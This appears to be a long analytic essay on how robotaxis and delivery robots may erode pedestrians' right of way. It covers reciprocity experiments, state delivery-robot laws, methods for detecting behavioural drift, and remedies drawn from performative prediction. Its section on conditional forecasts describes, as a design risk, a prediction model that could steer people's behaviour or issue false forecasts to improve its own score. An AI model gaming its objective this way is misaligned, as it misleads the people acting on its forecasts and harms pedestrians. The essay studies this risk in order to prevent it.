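In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night, away from any crosswalk. A few months later, the AI researcher Andrew Ng told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that pedestrians could help make such cars safe, and asked them to "please be lawful and please be considerate." He had invested in Drive.ai, a self-driving company that his wife co-founded.

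The fuller version of the proposal also put obligations on the company. In *Self-driving cars are here*, an essay announcing a service in Frisco, Texas, Ng argued that safety depends partly on how people behave around a car and that relying on AI alone would be unwise. Drive.ai painted its cars bright orange so that people would recognise them, and fitted panels that could show pedestrians that the car was waiting for them. It also promised to educate the community.

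Andrew Ng said that developers should ask people to be lawful and considerate instead of building AI that could cope with a pogo stick on a highway. Critics thought he was changing the standard that self-driving cars had to meet. The psychologist Gary Marcus observed that we already have trains, which are safe because they keep people out of the way. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who reproduced Ng's passage on his blog, objected that self-driving cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths without everyone having to learn new behaviour. Brad Ideas' *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* proposes the opposite rule, that developers should improve the car to suit the world as it is. Uber and Waymo both told the Los Angeles Times that this was their goal.

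The Arizona crash gives Ng's argument only limited support. A preliminary federal report found that the car's sensors had detected the woman but its software had dismissed the detection as a probable false alarm. A crosswalk might have given the software more information, but the fault was in the car.

The record of public campaigns offers better support. Maya Pindeus, whose company models pedestrian behaviour, pointed to the campaigns Germany and Austria began in the 1960s. Pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016, although much else about cars and roads changed in that time.

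Ng's request was fairly benign by the three tests. Asking people to obey the law takes away nothing they were entitled to. Asking them to be considerate could mean asking them to waive their priority, but he asked in public, where people could refuse, and many did object.

Silent adaptation gives them no such opportunity. Waymo said in 2018 that it did not depend on people changing, yet it later told Fowler that its cars look for signs such as forward motion. A pedestrian who wants one of those cars to stop may therefore have to learn to move in a way its software recognizes, even though nobody has asked her to.

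### Taking turns

Many road customs don't give priority to anyone in particular. Two drivers who keep meeting on a narrow lane may take turns, so that whoever gives way this time can claim to go first the next. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested what happens to this custom when the cars can avoid a crash by themselves.

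Three hundred people, recruited online, took part in 150 pairs. Each person drove a small robot car over the internet, watching through its camera, on a single-lane road where the pair's two cars met head-on. A driver could swerve off the road to let the other pass, but then moved 75 percent more slowly. Each pair played ten rounds. Drivers earned up to $1.50 a round for arriving quickly, and nothing if they took longer than 30 seconds.

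Deciding who gives way is a game of chicken. If a clear run is worth b and swerving reduces that by c, two players who take turns swerving each get 2b − c over two rounds, compared with 2b − 2c if both always swerve.

Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before an obstacle and left the driver to decide what to do next. Others had automatic steering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment if the driver hadn't. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds in which pairs were taking turns.

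| | No assistance | Automatic braking | Automatic steering | Both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0% | 5.3% |
| With messages | 24.7% | 32.0% | 0% | 5.3% |

Without messages, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which one driver let the other pass, from 34.6 to 48.6 percent. The rise in turn-taking from 5.3 to 7.3 percent was not statistically significant, so the evidence that braking helps is stronger for single concessions than for lasting reciprocity.

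Automatic steering cut the share of rounds with a concession from 34.6 to 4.7 percent, and no pair took turns. It also reduced crashes, which had happened in 10.7 percent of rounds without assistance. A driver with automatic steering had no reason to yield. If the other car swerved, her way was clear, and if it didn't, her own car would swerve for her, leaving her no worse off than if she had done it herself. The share of driving that Shirado and colleagues classed as purely self-interested rose from 13.6 to 79.3 percent.

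Payoffs may not be the whole explanation. In cars with both systems, letting the machine swerve cost more than swerving early, so pairs could have earned the most by taking turns, but they seldom did, even when they could send messages.

The effect also outlasted the assistance. In a supplementary experiment, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. They did not give way significantly more after losing it, whereas another 15 pairs, who gained automatic steering halfway through, changed their behaviour quickly. Fifteen pairs and five rounds are too few to rule out a slower recovery, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that people return to an old custom as soon as a machine stops interfering with it.

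It isn't obvious that this was an erosion, because the drivers with automatic steering benefited. They arrived 2.5 seconds sooner on average and earned more than any other group, including the pairs who took turns. Among people who could send messages, average earnings were 65.4 cents a round with automatic steering and 55.8 cents without assistance. Shirado and colleagues describe the difference, 14.7 percent, as a surcharge that unassisted drivers paid for the chance to reciprocate. But nobody chose which car to drive, so the figure can't show that anyone would willingly pay the surcharge.

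Players were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, regardless of what they earned, which is some sign that people valued what they had lost. If they had been shown both arrangements, some might have chosen courtesy and others the extra 10 cents. The custom passes the first test because people could reasonably expect it of each other. The second test remains unresolved, and the result on the third looks worrying.

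*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 240 people, compared the robot cars with virtual ones. Without automatic steering, pairs who could send messages took turns in 24.7 percent of rounds with robot cars and 17.3 percent with virtual ones. For pairs who could not send messages, the figures were 4.7 and 15.3 percent. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any version. One participant explained, "I knew that the automatic steering would save me". Participants without it more often wrote about "we" and about being courteous.

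The second study shared three researchers and much of its method with the first, so it is not an independent replication. In both, the same two people met ten times in a row, which makes reciprocity easier than among strangers on a street. Both cars had human drivers, and neither car predicted what anyone would do. The experiments are evidence that a safety system can change how people treat each other, but they don't show that people give way to machines.

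### Delivery robots with pedestrians' rights

Some legislatures have already decided who has right of way on sidewalks. FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* reports that Virginia passed the first law on delivery robots in 2017, giving them "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", and that Pennsylvania became the twelfth state with such a law in late 2020.

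Most of these laws give people priority over robots. New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* gives a robot a pedestrian's rights and duties on sidewalks and crosswalks, but requires it to yield to human pedestrians. West Virginia Legislature's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* and Florida House of Representatives' *Personal delivery devices* use almost the same words. This seems to require human drivers in those states to stop for a robot in a crosswalk as they would for a person. D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* avoids this by making robots yield to traffic.

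Drivers therefore lose priority under the state laws, by a public vote of their representatives. Pedestrians keep their priority on paper, but whether they keep it in practice may depend on the robot's weight and speed. According to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*, Pennsylvania allows robots of up to 550 pounds to travel at 12 miles per hour on the sidewalk, about four times walking speed, while Washington State limits them to 120 pounds. Many people would step aside for a 550-pound machine even if the law required it to yield. A wheelchair user might have nowhere to go, and accessibility advocates were among those who opposed the Pennsylvania law.

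Arizona made its law on delivery robots easy to reverse by giving it an expiry date. *Personal delivery device* (2025), a page on the state's rules, records that a 2018 act gave robots the rights and duties of pedestrians on sidewalks and crosswalks, and that the act has since expired. One company apparently still operates robots there, perhaps only on university campuses, but an expiry date still makes legislators decide again once people have seen how the arrangement works.

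### The objection that customs always adapt

Ng defended his proposal by pointing out that people have always adapted to new forms of transport. They learned not to stand in front of trains, and drivers learned to take care around school buses because children may run out. If customs are always changing, calling one change an erosion seems arbitrary.

His two examples differ in who gives way. People keep off railway tracks because a train can't stop in time, so they give way to the machine. Drivers slow down near a school bus to protect children, giving way to people on foot. Both adaptations are sensible, so we can't work out which side should adapt from the fact that people will.

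A better reply is that one company can now decide how a whole fleet drives. Road customs usually develop through many encounters between people who can each push back. Scientific American describes how residents of Rome cross calmly through traffic that makes visitors hesitate, because they know how local drivers will behave. One driver becoming pushier hardly affects such a custom, but a company can make thousands of cars pushier with one update. Where behaviour on a street has a tipping point, that could be enough to pass it.

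Central control is less new than this reply suggests. The motor clubs and car makers of the 1920s also acted together, and they changed the law as well as the custom. And one company can't set the custom on a street where robotaxis are a small share of the traffic. Central control could even make a bad change easier to undo, since a regulator can order a company to restore its old software but can't retrain every human driver in a city. Pedestrians' habits might take longer to recover.

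The reply is most convincing on the second test. People can't judge a change as a whole if they don't know it is happening. In 1925, a pedestrian in Los Angeles could read the ordinance and argue against it, and some did. A robotaxi in San Francisco drives on when it predicts with enough confidence that a pedestrian will wait, but she can't look up how much confidence is enough.

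## How the drift could be detected

In the running example, waiting rises from 30 to 75 percent and the final forecast is perfectly calibrated, so a company that monitored only its forecasts would find nothing wrong. Retraining wouldn't reveal the change either, because the model already fits the behaviour it has caused.

To detect drift, researchers have to record encounters in which a car and a person who wants to cross would reach the crosswalk at about the same time, so that one of them has to give way. For each encounter, they need to record where and when it happened, who went first, and whether the person gave up and walked away. They also need the same record for human drivers at the same crosswalks. Otherwise they can't tell whether robotaxis lowered the share of people who go first or it was already low.

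### Staged crossings

Traffic researchers already have a way to measure whether drivers yield. In *Evaluation of Sustained Enforcement, Education, and Engineering Measures on Pedestrian Crossings*, Morris, Craig and Van Houten (2019) used it at 16 marked crosswalks without signals, on streets with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour in Saint Paul, Minnesota.

1. The team marks a point 141 feet before the crosswalk. From there, a driver at the speed limit has room to react for one second and then brake to a stop without difficulty.
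2. A trained pedestrian arrives when a car is just beyond the mark, puts one foot in the road, keeps the other out of it and looks at the traffic without moving any further.
3. A second person records whether each driver yields and how far from the crosswalk, and notes any hard braking. Drivers who had already passed the mark don't count as failing to yield.
4. The pair make 20 crossings per visit, ten each, and return to the site twice a week in daylight and dry weather.

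Drivers in Saint Paul yielded 32 percent of the time before the city began its campaign. In Fowler's similar test in San Francisco, robotaxis stopped for him about 30 percent of the time. The streets and cities differ too much for a real comparison, but the Saint Paul figure shows how low the human baseline can be. To repeat Fowler's test properly, a team would need a mark 183 feet from the crosswalk, because the speed limit on his street is 35 miles per hour, and would have to cross as many times in front of human drivers as in front of robotaxis.

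In staged crossings, the pedestrian always behaves the same way, so any change in the yielding rate must come from the cars or their drivers. These crossings can test the first step of the loop, but they can't show whether ordinary people have learned to wait. The results could also understate how readily robotaxis yield to someone who keeps walking, since Waymo's cars check for forward motion and the trained pedestrian stands still. A team could alternate this script with one in which the pedestrian approaches the curb at a steady pace and stops only at the last moment. The difference between the two rates would show how much the pedestrian's movement affects whether cars yield.

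To study the second step, observers have to watch people who aren't following a script. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors Assessment of Pedestrian Roadway Crossing Behavior* (2014) recorded when pedestrians yielded to vehicles and when vehicles yielded to pedestrians in more than 70,000 unscripted crossings at 20 locations. On average, pedestrians yielded in 0.98 percent of crossings. A figure that low probably leaves out many people who stood at the curb until the road was clear, and a study of drift would need to include them.

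### How many encounters it takes

Suppose that people go first in 70 percent of encounters in one period, and researchers want to know whether the share has fallen a year later. The number of encounters they need in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two periods. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 70 to 65 percent, this comes to about 1,400 encounters per period. A fall to 60 percent is twice as large and takes only about 350.

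These figures hold only if every encounter is independent, and encounters at the same crosswalk aren't. They share sight lines, traffic and a neighbourhood, so researchers learn less from the twentieth than from the first. At one of the 20 locations in the FHWA study, pedestrians yielded in 6.67 percent of crossings, almost seven times the average, largely because many gave way to turning vehicles. If a study included that location in only one period, researchers could mistake its effect on the average for a trend.

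Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of encounters per site and ρ measures how alike encounters at one site are. If ρ is 0.05 and a team records 20 encounters per site, the multiplier is 1.95. Detecting the smaller fall then takes about 2,700 encounters at some 140 sites, and detecting the larger one takes about 680 at 35 sites. Adding sites helps more than staying longer at each one. With this ρ, 16 sites can never provide more information than 320 independent encounters, however long the team stays. Returning to the same crosswalks in both periods also helps a great deal, because lasting differences between them cancel out, leaving only differences in how they change.

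### Comparing cities before and after a launch

The share of people who go first might fall for reasons unrelated to robotaxis, such as the police no longer ticketing drivers or a new school opening. Researchers can account for some of these reasons by comparing a city where robotaxis are about to start operating with a similar city where they aren't.

1. Before the launch, they record encounters with human drivers at fixed crosswalks in both cities.
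2. After the launch, they return to the same crosswalks and record encounters with robotaxis and with human drivers separately.
3. They subtract the change in the comparison city from the change in the launch city.

Recording encounters with human drivers separately can reveal spillover, in which people carry a habit learned around robotaxis into encounters with everyone else. Say people go first in 70 percent of encounters in both cities before the launch. Afterwards, the figure in the launch city is 60 percent with robotaxis and 62 percent with human drivers, while in the comparison city it is 69 percent. Relative to the comparison city, the rate has fallen 9 points with robotaxis and 7 with human drivers. Someone who looked only at the launch city after the launch would see a 2-point gap between robotaxis and human drivers and conclude that little had happened. Spillover would be more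 dangerous if people instead learned that robotaxis always stop, because they might then step out in front of a human driver who doesn't.

The Saint Paul study suggests that spillover can be large, at least among drivers. Police enforced the crosswalk law at eight of the 16 sites, and yielding there rose to as much as 78 percent. At the eight sites without enforcement, yielding reached 61 percent, almost double the original figure for all 16. However, Morris and colleagues had no comparison city, and the campaign included flyers, news coverage and roadside signs across Saint Paul, so it also reached drivers at the sites without enforcement.

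A comparison between cities needs more data, because chance affects all four sets of encounters. Detecting a fall of 5 points takes about 2,800 encounters in each set, twice as many as before, even without the correction for clustering. Researchers also have to start collecting data before the launch. According to IIHS, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Only old footage, such as traffic camera recordings, could now supply a baseline for those cities.

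### Varying how assertive the cars are

A before-and-after comparison can show that behaviour changed when robotaxis arrived, but researchers need to estimate the distribution map to learn what people would do if the cars drove differently.

Existing logs may not be enough to detect the drift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that includes each past forecast as an input when predicting what a person did, to see whether the forecast itself made a difference. Researchers have used it to test whether a Wisconsin system that predicts which pupils will drop out of high school affects who does. The method works only if someone recorded the forecasts, and it loses its guarantees if the forecast is a smooth, fixed function of what the system observes. If a car forecasts this way, two pedestrians with identical observed features always get the same forecast, so researchers can't tell from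 the logs how either would have behaved under a different one.

A company could solve this by randomly assigning districts to one of several driving styles, which differ in how readily the car slows for someone at the curb, and keeping each style in place for several months. Observers would then record what share of people wait in each district. If the company changed the style at every encounter, it would measure only immediate reactions, because habits take many encounters to form. In the running example, districts where the cars acted on forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 would end up with 60 and 66 percent of people waiting, which gives the line's slope of 0.6. Finding a tipping point would take more than two styles.

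Online platforms routinely run such experiments. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix that showed some kinds of title more often and others less often, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The changes were about as large as those in the company's ordinary tests.

A company can't ethically assign some districts cars that ignore people with a legal right to cross, because pedestrians could be injured in such an experiment and haven't agreed to take part. It could compare its present style with styles that yield more, but this would reveal only the part of the map where people have the advantage. Even that comparison has risks, because on a multilane road a stopped car can hide a pedestrian from a driver overtaking it. The Saint Paul team recorded this danger separately and trained its pedestrians to watch for it. An independent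 ethics board would need to approve the styles and the roads, and decide in advance what would end the experiment.

### Performative power

The results of such an experiment can be expressed as a measure of the company's influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = the largest average distance between z(u) and z_f(u) that any available action f can produce

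Here z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what that person would do if the firm took action f, such as updating its software. The average is over everyone affected. Because P is the largest such effect, measuring the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on P. At the stable point of the running example, 75 percent of people wait. With cars that always give way, only 30 percent would wait. If the company can switch to such cars, its performative power is at least 0.45.

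The measure ignores the direction of change, which is useful when people may react in opposite ways. If a new style makes half the pedestrians wait 10 percentage points more often and the other half 10 points less often, the overall share doesn't change, but performative power is still at least 0.10. A high value isn't evidence of erosion, because the measure ignores direction and because a company may have this power without using it.

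Hardt and colleagues show that competition can eliminate performative power. In their model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because people can leave a firm that demands too much of them. But pedestrians can't choose which company's cars come down their street.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) describe the first experiment to measure performative power. They built a browser extension called Powermeter that rearranged web search results at random before the user saw them. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google, by 85 people. The top result normally got 43 percent of clicks. Moving it down one place reduced that to 24 percent, and moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. By this measure, Google's power over clicks on its top result is therefore at least 0.27 for these users.

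Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Click data collected under any one of these orders would have seemed to confirm that the order was right, just as recordings at a stable crosswalk seem to confirm the forecast. Only the random rearrangement showed how much of the top result's success came from its position.

The method assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how the user responds to later searches. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small to protect this assumption, and report that the European Commission had to abandon a similar experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. At a crosswalk, however, researchers want to measure what people carry over from one encounter to the next, which is another reason to randomise by district. Powermeter's users had also agreed to take part and could remove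 the extension at any time.

### Seeing whether habits return

In a withdrawal test, a company stops the system or restores its earlier behaviour, and researchers see whether people also return to their earlier behaviour. Restoring an older driving style is more informative than removing the cars, because observers can keep recording encounters with robotaxis as well as with human drivers. They would record these encounters at the same crosswalks for several months before and after the change.

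If people soon go first as often as they used to after the system is withdrawn, they were responding to how the cars drove. A slow return would point to habit. No return at all would be harder to interpret, because the habit may have become permanent or the robotaxis may never have caused the change. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by withdrawing the system in some randomly chosen districts and not in others. They would also have to wait long enough, because drivers in Shirado's experiments did not resume giving way in the five rounds after they lost automatic steering.

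*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports something close to a withdrawal test of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. A browser extension hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. The 1,065 participants included a third group, which the extension sent to Google's conversational search. On searches that would have produced a summary, people who didn't see it averaged 0.61 clicks to ordinary websites per search, compared with 0.38 for those who did. The two groups behaved alike on other searches, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference.

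People still clicked on websites once the summaries were gone. The experiment can't show whether they clicked as much as they had before Google introduced summaries, because it has no record of the same people from that time. A withdrawal test at a crosswalk would have the same limitation unless it included a baseline from before the launch.

### How far a person departs from her usual path

The share of people who go first doesn't reflect smaller adjustments, such as slowing down or walking behind the car. Robotics researchers have developed finer measures of a robot's influence, which Sagheb and colleagues list in their 2025 paper. Some compare the future paths of the robot and the person. Others test whether a person behaves differently when the robot is absent, or measure how far the person's behaviour departs from what they would normally do.

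A woman who walks at 1.4 metres per second and pauses for 3 seconds to let a self-driving car pass is 4.2 metres behind where she would otherwise have been. Researchers could average that distance over many crossings. Human-driven cars also delay pedestrians, so researchers would have to subtract the average distance lost to those cars in the same place.

Researchers can't observe the same crossing with and without the self-driving car, so they need a model of how the pedestrian would have walked without it. If they train the model on recent recordings from a street where people have already learned to hang back, it will predict hanging back even without the car, and the car will appear to have little influence. The model has to be trained on recordings made before the cars arrived, or on streets without them.

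Sagheb and colleagues object that not every departure from normal behaviour is meaningful. They count a robot's action as influence only if it changes the person's strategy and earns the robot a higher reward. This definition suits engineers who want to control how their robot affects people, but it is too narrow for detecting erosion. A pedestrian who takes a longer route to avoid robotaxis has lost something even if no robotaxi arrives any sooner.

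### What operators report in 2026

California's autonomous vehicle rules changed on 28 April 2026. The table summarises the main records that companies must now send to the state, based on California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) and California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

| Record | Which permits it covers | What it leaves out |
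|---|---|---|
| Crashes | All | Encounters that end without a crash |
| Miles driven | All | How many pedestrians the cars met |
| Vehicles stuck in a traffic lane | Driverless testing and commercial service | Cars that stop and then drive on by themselves |
| Hard braking | Testing only | Cars that slow gently or not at all |
| Police notices of violations | All | Failures to yield that no officer saw |

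The braking reports come closest to the data needed to study drift, because each one includes the location and the type of object that the car braked for. More hard stops for pedestrians could mean that people were becoming bolder. But companies have to report braking only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, and only when the car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The rule also doesn't apply to cars with a commercial service permit, which include the robotaxis that most pedestrians meet.

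The same rules ended an older requirement to report disengagements, the times when a test driver took over or the self-driving system shut off. Those reports never covered commercial service either.

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo voluntarily supplies its driverless mileage, so it was the only company whose crash rate IIHS could calculate. IIHS concluded that the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand. Waymo's researchers also publish their own comparisons. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash.

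None of these records shows who went first when nobody crashed. The fleets' sensors could supply much of that information, including for human drivers. The study of cut-in gaps, for example, used Waymo's recordings to measure behaviour around nearby human-driven cars. Researchers would need a count of encounters at each crosswalk, including those where the person waited or gave up, and the software version each car was running. Without the version, they couldn't tell whether a change in who goes first began with the pedestrians or with an update to the cars.

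## How the drift could be prevented

In the running example, the cars slow down less as the forecast of waiting goes up, so more people wait. The most direct remedy is to stop the forecast from affecting how the cars drive wherever people have the right to go first.

### Yielding whatever the forecast

In California, a driver's duty to yield to a pedestrian depends on where the pedestrian is. A driver must yield to someone crossing in a crosswalk even if he is sure that she would stop for him. A robotaxi could follow the same rule by ignoring any prediction that a person in a crosswalk will wait. It could still use predictions to be more careful, for instance when a child looks about to run out between parked cars.

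The law is less clear about someone standing at the curb, so a softer rule might suit that case. A regulator could cap the forecast that cars may act on. Suppose the cap is 0.30, the share of people who waited when the cars always gave way. However many people the model expects to wait, the cars slow down as if only 30 percent would, which gives

p(0.30) = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.48

Retraining correctly raises the model's forecast to 0.48, but the cars keep acting on 0.30, so waiting stays at 48 percent instead of climbing to 75. A strict rule that cars always give way would hold waiting at 30 percent. A cap above 0.75 would make no difference, because the forecast never gets that high.

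The level of the cap matters even more with the S-shaped response, where the tipping point is at 0.5. If a regulator imposes a cap of 0.45 after the forecast has reached 0.9, the cars act on 0.45 and 42.5 percent of people wait. The next forecast is below the cap, and further retraining moves the share who wait towards zero. With a cap of 0.55, the share would stay at 57.5 percent. A regulator who didn't know where the tipping point was would do better to set the cap too low than too high.

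Cars that gave way this readily would lose some time, but traffic would mostly keep moving, contrary to the usual objection. In the running example, the cap means that people go first in 52 of every 100 encounters instead of 25, so cars give way 27 more times. If giving way delays a car by 10 seconds each time, a trip with ten encounters takes 27 seconds longer on average, which passengers would notice on a short trip. Traffic might come to a standstill at a crosswalk outside a busy station, where someone new arrives every few seconds. A city can install a signal there that gives each side a turn. Pedestrians would lose some priority, but through a public decision that they could see and contest.

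Cars would also waste time slowing for people who didn't want to cross. A car could limit this by slowing enough for the person to start crossing, waiting a couple of seconds, and moving on if they stayed put. Someone who hesitates, as Fowler did, would then get a real chance to cross. The car would have to signal clearly what it was about to do, or it and the pedestrian could end up waiting for each other.

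No published study appears to have tested a robotaxi fleet that must yield based on where people stand. The nearest evidence is that human drivers in Saint Paul yielded far more often once police enforced the crosswalk law. Waymo may already have much of the technology, since its onboard software checks each path against traffic laws and its patent describes a car that can yield to someone predicted to wait. But a rule based on where people stand would not help someone who has learned to stay away from the curb when a robotaxi is coming.

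### Forecasts for each thing the car might do

A forecaster can escape some self-defeating forecasts by predicting what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast of many infections then leads to few, and a forecast of few leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. The forecaster can instead predict many infections without distancing and few with it. The policy makers then choose distancing, infections stay low, and the forecast is correct.

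This works because the forecast affects infections only through the decision about distancing, so once we know the decision, the forecast makes no further difference. Boeken and colleagues call this condition forecast-invariance. Extending 2023 work by Oesterheld and colleagues, they prove that if we know only which things influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when this condition holds.

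At the crosswalk, a conditional forecast might be that 90 percent of people will wait if the car keeps its speed and 30 percent will wait if it gives way. A planner given only the first number might treat nearly everyone as content to wait, even though 70 percent would cross if the car gave way.

Making a forecast conditional doesn't remove the incentive to steer people. Companies can judge forecasts with a scoring rule, which scores a forecast against what then happened. A rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score, and squared error is proper as long as the forecaster can't influence the outcome. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. If he falsely announces a terrible jam there, everyone takes Route B, which is easier to predict. He gets a good score for Route B, and nobody tests his forecast for Route A.

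A pedestrian model could gain in the same way. Its expected squared error is 0.09 when the car keeps its speed and 0.21 when the car gives way, because a crowd that splits 90 to 10 is easier to predict than one that splits 30 to 70. If the model wrongly forecast that people would wait even for a car that gave way, the planner would have no reason to slow the car, and nobody would discover the mistake. This could happen only if training rewarded the model for the effects of its forecasts, as with the hidden incentives that Krueger and colleagues studied.

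Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule out this kind of manipulation in general, and they offer two ways around it. The first rewards the forecaster for the benefit to whoever acts on the forecast, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small for the forecaster to gain by causing a worse decision. For a robotaxi, someone would have to decide whose benefit counts. If only the passenger's travel time counted, the reward would not favor misleading the planner, but an honest forecast could still lead the car to drive past everyone without yielding.

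The second solution is to score only the error that a better forecast could have avoided. Expected squared error has two parts:

(p − θ)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's own mistake, and the second is how unpredictable people are. Steering benefits the forecaster because it lowers the second part, as the running example shows.

| Forecast in use (θ) | Share who wait (p) | Forecaster's mistake | People's unpredictability | Total error |
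|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (stable point) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 1.00 (optimum) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A company that minimises total error gains by pushing the forecast to 1. If it counts only the forecaster's mistake, the same move makes its score worse. Boeken and colleagues give a formula that estimates this mistake without bias from as few as two observations of each action, so a company could use it in practice. The formula removes the reward for steering, but it doesn't prevent the drift that ordinary retraining causes. Waiting would stay at 75 percent, because the forecast at the stable point contains no mistake.

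Conditional forecasts fail when the forecast affects people other than through the car's action. This is unlikely within one encounter, since a pedestrian sees only what the car does. Over months, though, past forecasts affect how the whole fleet drives, and people form habits in response. The share who wait when a car keeps its speed might then rise from 60 to 90 percent, and the conditional forecast would rise with it. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They mention Covid forecasters who made only short-term predictions, so that new policies would have little time to affect the result. Cars already forecast only a few seconds ahead, but pedestrians react within those seconds.

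Applying the theory to a street raises other problems. Its main results assume that nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome, but human drivers go mostly when they can see that someone is hesitant, and that hesitancy also affects whether the person steps out. The theory also assumes a short list of possible actions, whereas a car's speed varies continuously. Under ideal conditions, one round of retraining would produce a forecast that is both stable and optimal, but one of those conditions is that every action has some chance of being taken whatever the forecast. A car would therefore sometimes have to drive on when the forecast was that the person would step out.

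### Penalising changes in people's behaviour

A company could instead change what it rewards in training. The mildest such change is to give the software no credit for making people more predictable. A robotaxi company could do this by testing every version of its software on the same mix of streets rather than giving each version its own district, much as Krueger and colleagues moved copies of a recommender between groups of users. The best experiments for measuring drift, however, keep one driving style in a district for months. The company could still run them, as long as it never used the forecast errors from those experiments to choose its software.

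This would prevent steering from 75 percent waiting to 90, but not the climb to 75, because ordinary retraining already ignores its own effects. To prevent the climb, the company would have to penalise it. Suppose it adds a penalty for moving people away from a baseline b, the share who would wait without its influence:

PR(θ) = 0.30 − 0.20θ² + λ(0.3 + 0.6θ − b)²

Here λ sets how heavily the change counts. With λ = 10 and a baseline of 0.30, the total is lowest when θ is 0, and 30 percent of people wait. If the company measures its baseline late, when 75 percent are already waiting, the same penalty preserves the drift instead of preventing it. The total is then lowest when θ is about 0.79, and about 78 percent wait.

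A baseline recorded before launch, or in a city without robotaxis, avoids that mistake but can preserve habits that human drivers forced on pedestrians. Another possible baseline is the legal rule that everyone who wants to use a crosswalk goes first. This requires no old recordings, but someone would have to judge who wanted to cross, and the company would be penalised when a pedestrian waved its car on.

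A penalty on all change would also discourage useful learning, such as people learning not to step out in front of cars that are too close to stop. The company could instead apply the penalty only when someone waits despite having the right of way and being able to cross safely. This would probably be fairer, but it would take more judgement to measure.

Such penalties worked in Carroll and colleagues' tests with simulated users, but nobody appears to have tried them with pedestrians. A penalty would also make the forecasts less accurate. With the early baseline, the expected error rises from 0.1875 to 0.30, partly because a forecast of 0 is wrong when 30 percent of people wait. A cap of 0 would produce the same driving while still allowing a correct forecast of 30 percent, with an error of 0.21. At crosswalks, a rule therefore looks simpler than a penalty and less harmful to accuracy. Penalties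 may be more useful where no law specifies who should go first.

### Cars that are harder to push around

These remedies all protect people from machines that don't give way. Some researchers worry more about people who take advantage of machines, partly because a company may respond by making its whole fleet more assertive. They propose controlled assertiveness, in which a car usually gives way, but not so reliably that pushing ahead always works.

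In *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023) argue for this using a model from evolutionary game theory. Large numbers of human drivers and automated cars meet on a narrow road with gravel at its edges. Each can be cautious or aggressive, and the human drivers gradually shift towards whichever has worked better for them. They respond to everyday gains and losses but can't judge the small remaining risk of an accident. If the cars are always cautious, the human drivers end up always being aggressive. In one type of encounter, this raises the accident risk from 0.78 per 1,000 encounters, when both sides are cautious, to 1.09.

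The researchers' alternative is to make cars cautious slightly less often than a threshold of about 74 percent, calculated from the paper's payoffs for this type of encounter. Below that threshold, people do best by always being cautious rather than aggressive. The averages below are calculated from the same payoffs.

| | People's payoff | Cars' payoff | Total | Accidents per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
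| Cars always cautious, people never | 96.8 | 17.9 | 114.7 | 1.09 |
| People always cautious, cars just under 74% of the time | 52.9 | 73.8 | 126.7 | 0.86 |

The new policy cuts the risk by about a fifth and raises the total payoff by a tenth, but it cuts people's payoff by almost half and quadruples the cars'. A company that optimised for safety and total benefit could therefore deliberately transfer the practical right of way to its cars, and would have figures showing that the total benefit had risen.

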